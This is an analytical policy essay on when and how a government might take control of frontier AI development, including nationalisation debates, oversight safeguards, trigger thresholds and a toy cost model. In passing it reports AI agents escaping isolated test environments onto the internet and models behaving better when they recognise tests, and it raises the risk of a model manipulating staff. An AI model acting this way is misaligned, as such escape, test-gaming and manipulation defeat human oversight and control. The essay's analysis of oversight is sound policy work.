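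The government could also get a chance to take control for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for public ownership if investors lose faith in the two companies. They point to America's history of fostering technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications, and want models aligned with democratic values instead of corporate profits. A company that has run out of money has little bargaining power, however good its models are. So a financial crash before the explosion might let the government take control early and at a low price, without having to prove that AI had become dangerous.

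Some company leaders might not resist. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. If he meant it, OpenAI and the government could agree on terms more easily while neither was desperate.

### Would an early government project be more careful?

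Competition discourages caution because if a company delays a training run to do more tests, a less careful rival may overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its own safeguards if such a rival was outpacing it. A single government project could apply one set of limits to all frontier development without worrying about domestic competitors. An early start would also give officials time to learn how training works before they had to decide whether to stop it.

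Competition has some benefits for safety, however. Companies examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research partly to look responsible, and have a reason to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merged project would lose these benefits, and the remaining race with China might well get worse. The government might also be worse at judging safety than the companies, at least at first, because it has few people with the right expertise.

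Secrecy would make that problem worse. The June 2026 order was meant to protect people from a faulty safeguard, but it also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, from systems it was evaluating. This stopped some of the world's most experienced testers from looking for more faults. The order was an improvised response to one problem. A planned project could give trusted foreign testers clearances if it decided to do so in advance, but security officials usually have more to lose from letting in a spy than from shutting out a good researcher.

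Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made a broader objection on a podcast that month. He warned that classifying the government's AI tests and centralizing oversight in the intelligence agencies could lead to "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). If intelligence agencies decide who may use the best models, the public and independent researchers may fall far behind a few approved users. Ball had joined OpenAI, which earns money by selling access, so he has an interest in the question. His concern is still reasonable, because outsiders cannot check the quality of the NSA's classified tests under June's executive order.

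Matthew Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worries about what happens after the government starts using a model. He says secrecy keeps lawmakers and the public from learning when AI makes mistakes, and that the Pentagon is deploying models without the rigorous trials of earlier administrations. This is a good reason to doubt that military control would automatically mean more caution, since a department that wants a model quickly may be tempted to skip tests, much like a company that wants to sell it.

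Expertise can also disappear for political reasons. Defense One reported that in 2026 an acting director of national intelligence removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days. Two senior Democrats on intelligence matters warned him about the cuts. A government that spent three years training AI specialists could lose them just as quickly after an election or a quarrel. Officials who want to keep their jobs may also learn not to show a president evidence that his project is unsafe.

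Researchers may also leave on their own, and secrecy would limit what they could say afterwards. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) recounts that when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in 2026, he said publicly that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Someone who left a classified project for the same reason could risk prosecution by explaining why, so Congress might never hear the warning.

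### Safeguards that take time

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a single government-run project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should run one. The features differ greatly in how long they would take to build.

| Safety feature | What it would do | What would probably take longest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Make technical staff report dangerous capabilities, and protect those who dissent | Developing reliable tests and changing whistleblower law |
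| Emergency pauses | Let staff halt training, and require evidence of safety before it resumes | Learning how to show that a very advanced model is safe |
| Board oversight | Give civilian experts binding power over major training runs and internal uses of AI | Passing an act of Congress and finding qualified members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check that the project follows its rules, and separately estimate the chance of catastrophe | Finding people who understand both AI and auditing |
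| Intelligence and crisis planning | Track China's progress and plan for theft, threats of war or an internal coup | Gathering good intelligence |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI | Designing, making and installing new chips |
| Plan for automated research | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up the work | Training enough people to review what the AI does |

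The simplest emergency pause could be ready within days, since stopping a training run is technically easy. Any member of the technical staff could request a pause, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop production. A senior person would always be on duty to carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model in case it had become good at manipulating people. A pause of more than an hour or so would need approval from someone more senior.

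Emergency reporting could also start quickly and improve with practice. In 1959, the United States set up a system to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, the average delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for AI, with regular drills. A project that began a year before the explosion could make most of its mistakes in drills before the explosion started.

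The verification project is the clearest example of work that cannot be rushed. She cites a proposal's estimate that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes of chips that would refuse forbidden tasks. The chips would then still have to be manufactured and installed. At a multiplier of 10, those 18 months alone would bring 15 years of algorithmic progress. The work does not need access to secret models, so she would put it in a national laboratory outside the main project, and a government could begin it without taking over any company.

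The board would be slow to set up because it would need a law to give it real authority. A president could appoint advisers in a week, but could also ignore them. The Manhattan Project had a panel of four physicists whose recommendations were not binding, and the board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities still cannot force the Energy Department to accept its advice. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give an AI board real authority, with a supermajority required for its most serious decisions. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law during a crisis of a few weeks, and a president who already controlled the project would have less reason to sign it.

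Money and time may not be enough to produce good evidence of safety. She wants developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe, before each major step. Nobody yet knew how to make a complete one for models well beyond those of 2025. Models may also recognize tests and behave better during them. She concludes that a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. An early start would give researchers more time to work on the problem, but would help only if the government was willing to wait when they had no answer.

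A more practical difficulty is that people may not be able to review automated research fast enough. If AI made research 30 times faster, a project with 100 reviewers might need at least 3,000 to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a firm limit on the speed-up. A project that started early could set this limit before reaching it. One that started late might take over a company already well past the limit, and would then have to slow the research down while worrying about China.

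Her plans include a response to a coup from inside the project, which might mean an emergency shutdown or calling in the military. That could work against a rogue manager or a small group of researchers, but not against the president, who commands the military. She leaves the wider problem of concentrated power out of her proposal. People the president cannot dismiss, such as judges and members of Congress, would need to hold much of the power to deal with it.

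### Private, public or widely held?

Some people reject government control of AI no matter when it starts. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that government control would replace experiment and competition with political favors. His historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and prices. The board had become so protective of the airlines that Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run it, concluded that the best reform was to abolish it.

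Thierer also cites more recent evidence from the Trump administration, which has taken stakes or special shares in about a dozen companies and used its position in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar influence over AI companies could pressure them to change what their models tell people. This would threaten free speech even if the government never intervened directly in training, and it could begin with a small investment made for other reasons. By June 2026, senior officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

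His argument is weaker as a response to an intelligence explosion. Airline regulation did harm mainly by keeping out new companies and ideas, whereas people who fear superintelligence want some ideas to arrive more slowly. He would deal with the risks through taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Such laws take time to pass, so his approach would also need an early start, though not by security agencies.

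By contrast, Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies without paying for them. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks a few very rich people should not be allowed to own it. He calls this a "sovereignty question", meaning that the people, not the owners, should decide.

Ackerman's argument about who should decide is persuasive, particularly if company leaders themselves believe their product could kill everyone. But his legal plan is weak, because the Defense Production Act does not transfer ownership and the Fifth Amendment rules out seizure without payment. Seizure under a defense law would also probably give defense officials control of the AI, even though Ackerman dislikes how deeply AI is already becoming embedded in what he calls the security state. Public ownership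 gives the public control only if elected representatives can see what the project is doing and overrule the people running it.

Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to give neither companies nor the government full control. One or more companies would build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would set safety rules, vet staff and be able to forbid a dangerous AI model, but would promise not to seize the companies. Either a company or the government could then block a reckless plan. China could invest too, perhaps under a 20% limit for any one country, and owning a share might make it less inclined to race or sabotage the project.

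Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Within the United States, however, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, so most Americans would have a larger formal stake in a national project than in a company, provided that the project stayed under democratic control.

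The model depends on the government making a promise early and keeping it later, when breaking it would be most tempting. Bostrom suggests treaties, and data centers spread across several countries so that no government could seize them all. Foreign governments might even hold digital keys that would let several of them, acting together, switch off American data centers if Washington broke the promise. These measures would make the promise more believable, but storing the AI's weights abroad would make them easier to steal, and the Pentagon probably wouldn't accept letting foreign governments switch off American data centers.

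A fast explosion would strain the arrangement further. Bostrom admits that ordinary regulation could not keep up, and that the government might have to place representatives inside the company or partner with it. If the stakes were high enough, the president might join the meetings. The company would still have its shareholders, but at that point it would find it very difficult to refuse the government.

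## Can a government prepare early and take control late?

A government could try to avoid the drawbacks of both an early and a late start. It would gather information, hire experts and pass conditional laws now, leave the companies in charge, and take control only if AI reached an agreed stage. This might have far fewer drawbacks than an early takeover, but officials would have to recognize that stage in time and then act.

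### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change while few people depend on it, but, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). Once people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of the car, whose design manufacturers could easily have changed in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would eventually cause.

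A fast intelligence explosion would leave much less time between the two stages than the decades governments had to notice smog and debate exhaust rules. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast puts about a year between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, so officials might have only a few months between good evidence and the last date when acting would help. A carmaker can fit a cleaner exhaust to next year's model, but some mistakes with AI would be permanent, such as letting model weights be stolen.

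AI is also already hard to steer in some ways, although its largest effects have not happened yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that late control fails because groups with a stake in a technology form around it and resist control. Investors, chipmakers and the Pentagon already have such a stake in AI. Officials who wait to learn more therefore give up less freedom to steer AI than Collingridge's theory suggests, because they have already lost some of it.

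Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes why it was hard for governments to act early. When policymakers looked only at what AI could do at the time, he writes, it seemed about as important as the latest consumer app, and even a willing government would have struggled to design the right policies. Many safety advocates, including his company, therefore asked for measures that would "preserve optionality" and make a fast reaction possible later.

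### What a government could do now

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn that approach into a strategy. The two legal scholars want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

1. AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks.
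3. A technology with so many military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building competent institutions takes years, so it has to begin before the AI exists.

The strategy is radical mainly in its budget. Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost any amount on preparation, as long as the spending did not slow innovation. They argue that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth paying for. That is a good argument for spending money, but people who understand frontier AI are scarcer than money. The Institute for Law & AI's staffing study found that clearances and hiring rules would delay even experts who were willing to join the government.

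Most of the proposals are about information. Winter and Bullock want companies to report safety tests and security measures to the federal government, as a rule proposed under President Biden would have required. They say about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. This is a light burden, but the reports would be too infrequent if research sped up greatly. At an AI R&D multiplier of 10, a company that reported every three months would make two and a half years of algorithmic progress, measured at the ordinary pace, between reports. A better rule would require more frequent reports as research accelerated.

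They also want to protect whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law protects only certain employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who tell the government about a serious and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. This matters for an intelligence explosion because a company can legally speed up its own research, so an engineer who noticed a tenfold speed-up might have no crime to report.

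The strategy has support inside the industry. In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agrees with all the recommendations in Clark (2026). His support suggests that a frontier company could accept them, although a company might also welcome a strategy that delays stricter rules.

A few months earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had reached similar conclusions in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). The paper says the government needs to know what AI can do, change policy quickly and contain damage after an incident. It recommends writing contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, so that officials would not have to start from nothing. It also recommends planning how to make testing and information sharing compulsory if voluntary methods fail. CNAS expected companies to share less as they had more to lose from openness. The testing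 agreements and accord of 2026 are still voluntary, so the government would need such a plan if a company stopped cooperating.

Exercises in Europe showed what happens when officials have no agreed point at which to act. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government could no longer limit the danger by pressuring one company.

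The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They wanted to agree in advance on thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a crisis, and they wanted independent experts who could assess a model without relying on its developer. The scenario involved cyberattacks, so officials at least knew something was wrong. With a threshold for faster AI research, they would have to recognize a crisis without any visible victims.

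### A toy comparison

A simple calculation shows when preparing is better than waiting or taking control early. All the numbers are invented. Let

- p = 0.3 be the chance of a fast explosion
- L = 100 be the loss if one comes and the government is unprepared
- E = 40 be the cost of early control, including any harm it does
- K = 5 be the cost of preparing
- r = 0.4 be the share of the loss that remains after preparing.

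Assume that early control prevents the whole loss but costs E whether or not the explosion comes, and that a slow explosion leaves everyone enough time to respond. The expected costs are then:

- waiting: pL = 0.3 × 100 = 30
- early control: E = 40
- preparing: K + prL = 5 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 17

Preparing is the cheapest option, but changing one number can reverse the order.

| What changes | Waiting | Early control | Preparing | Cheapest |
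|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 40 | 17 | Preparing |
| A fast explosion is very unlikely (p = 0.05) | 5 | 40 | 7 | Waiting |
| A fast explosion is almost certain (p = 0.9) | 90 | 40 | 41 | Early control |
| Preparation barely helps (r = 0.9) | 30 | 40 | 32 | Waiting |
| The loss would be far larger (L = 500) | 150 | 40 | 65 | Early control |
| Early control does little harm (E = 15) | 30 | 15 | 17 | Early control |

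With the other numbers unchanged, preparing has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a fast explosion is between about 8% and 87%. People who disagree strongly about how AI will develop could therefore agree on preparing. But this holds only if preparation prevents much of the loss. If r is 0.9, preparing never has the lowest expected loss. Waiting does when the chance of a fast explosion is below 40%, and early control does when it is above that.

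The value of r depends on how the government prepares. Suppose most of the loss would come from China stealing the weights. Reports and contingency plans would then leave r close to 1, while secure data centers could make it much lower. Those data centers would also raise K.

The assumption that early control prevents the whole loss is optimistic, because a government project might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. The fifth row therefore does not show that an early takeover would be safe if superintelligence could kill everyone.

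### When should the trigger go off?

An if-then rule, as Winter and Bullock call it, imposes a requirement only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law might require weekly reports once a company's AI R&D multiplier reached 2, and let officials pause training once it reached 5. The condition has to be met early enough for the measure to work.

Kokotajlo's simplest forecast gives a rough way to work backward. He assumes that AI's gain in coding speed above 1x doubles every five months. If the AI R&D multiplier grew in the same way, the right trigger would be

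trigger = 1 + (M − 1) ÷ 2^(T/5)

where M is the multiplier at which control has to be working and T is the lead time in months. If a government needs control by 10x and its measure takes ten months, the trigger should be about 3.3x. If the measure takes 20 months, the trigger should be about 1.6x, which Anthropic had probably passed by October 2026.

Any delay in measurement adds to the lead time. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. Adding that delay to a ten-month lead time lowers the trigger from 3.3x to a little under 2.4x, roughly the multiplier that METR's October assessment implies for Anthropic. The exact figures are unreliable because the growth rate is a guess, but a government clearly has to act on weaker evidence when measurement is slow.

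A company can measure its own progress fastest, but it has a commercial reason to understate it. An outside evaluator such as METR is more independent but depends on the company for data. Government testers could demand access if Congress gave them the power, but they would need experts who could tell when a company was showing them the wrong evidence.

Officials also need access to models that companies have not released, but the June 2026 order offers it only shortly before release. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's recent figures include an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2, the best model the company had released. The public knows about this model because OpenAI chose to publish the figures. OpenAI also chose to disclose, in July 2026, the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and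 getting onto the internet without permission.

A trigger can also become outdated. California's governor vetoed a 2024 AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Because Congress would have to pass a new law to change a number written into a statute, they would let a regulator update the trigger's definition, even though this gives unelected officials more power.

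### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated what such a trigger should measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. If a model consistently gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead.

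Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

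Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but pointed out that loss covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as its developer wants.

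A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though its models improved greatly. A government that used loss as its only trigger would have seen almost no progress then. Loss has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it may be more useful now, but another change in training methods could make it misleading again.

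Kaplan's second objection is that companies could avoid the limit with almost no effort by changing their training methods so that the loss got worse but the model did not. Honest companies would also be hard to compare, because they divide text into pieces differently and train on different data. His third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give AI goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

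Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring an intelligence explosion but is also the hardest to estimate. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to tell whether a trigger set at 2x would have gone off. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, nonetheless thinks the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

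Another option is to limit a company's computing power directly. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work would count toward such a limit, because a company could otherwise relabel its research as safety work or product development. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore anything that needs little computing power. Ignoring such work could become a problem in an intelligence explosion, because a long series of small experiments might produce a very good algorithm.

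Since every measure has a serious weakness, a government would do better to use several and tie weak evidence to mild responses. For example, a sudden fall in loss could lead to an inspection, while officials could stop a training run only with strong evidence from several sources. A company would then spend a few days answering questions after a false alarm.

### When *AI 2040: Plan A* has governments act

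AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Kokotajlo expects an American president to face the decision in 2028 or 2029, so the government would step in one or two years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The United States would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

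Its main purpose would be to gain time. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting AI development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year." The extra years would let researchers work on keeping AI under control and let governments make policy. They would also reduce the danger of sudden mass unemployment or of a few companies and countries gaining too much power. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the White House makes many of its plans to stay ahead of China.

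Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each could take its time without fearing that the other was cutting corners. The deal would require a lot of preparation before the president's decision, especially on the technology for checking how each country uses its chips, which takes a long time to build.

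The 2028 date may already be too late. In November 2026 the group thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive during 2027, so a president who waited until 2028 could be negotiating after AI had taken over most of the research. The plan could include an earlier decision, but verification would then have to be ready earlier too. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses Plan A's advice but calls the plan halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and expects the real world to be harder for people to understand than the one the plan describes.

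### Would preparation bring early control anyway?

Officials who have new powers and a large staff may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this concern as legitimate, but reply that elected politicians can oversee the regulators, and that reports, tests and whistleblower protections give officials little power to abuse.

They were more worried about emergency powers, and deliberately left out any large expansion of laws such as the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had persuaded them that a government might use such powers to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they recognized that a president might need to take the same actions in a real emergency.

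A government that followed this advice could be well informed about an intelligence explosion and still have no legal power to stop a training run. Congress is unlikely to grant that power in time once an explosion began, since it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. It could instead pass a law in advance that would grant the power only after an independent body confirmed that a trigger had been met. The power would expire after a few months unless Congress renewed it. This would be harder for a president to abuse than a general emergency power, although a president who appointed the independent body could still influence its findings.

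### Would officials obey the trigger?

A government may be less willing to act on a threshold it agreed to in calm conditions once acting would harm its own interests. In the European exercises, the government had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. American officials would also have to worry about the stock market and about China catching up. They could avoid the decision by disputing whether the threshold had been reached. Anthropic and Cotra already disagreed in autumn 2026 over whether the company had reached its own threshold for faster AI research.

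Concrete incidents may be harder to dispute than a threshold based on a gradual rise in the multiplier, which would give a government no equally obvious moment to act. In September an AI agent got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it. The company responded by pausing work on its strongest models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. It could end the pause whenever it liked.

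A law can make a trigger harder to ignore by having the measure tied to it take effect automatically unless officials publicly suspend it. A president who wanted to let training continue would then have to explain why. A false alarm would cause more disruption under this design, so it suits a temporary step, such as a two-week pause, better than a takeover.

The toy comparison can include both problems. Suppose there is a 20% chance that preparation leads straight to early control, at the full cost of 40. If it doesn't, there is a 40% chance that officials ignore the trigger and preparation prevents none of the loss. The expected cost of preparing then rises from 17 to about 28, slightly less than the 30 for waiting. If officials always acted on the trigger, the expected cost would fall to less than 23, a saving greater than the original cost of preparing.
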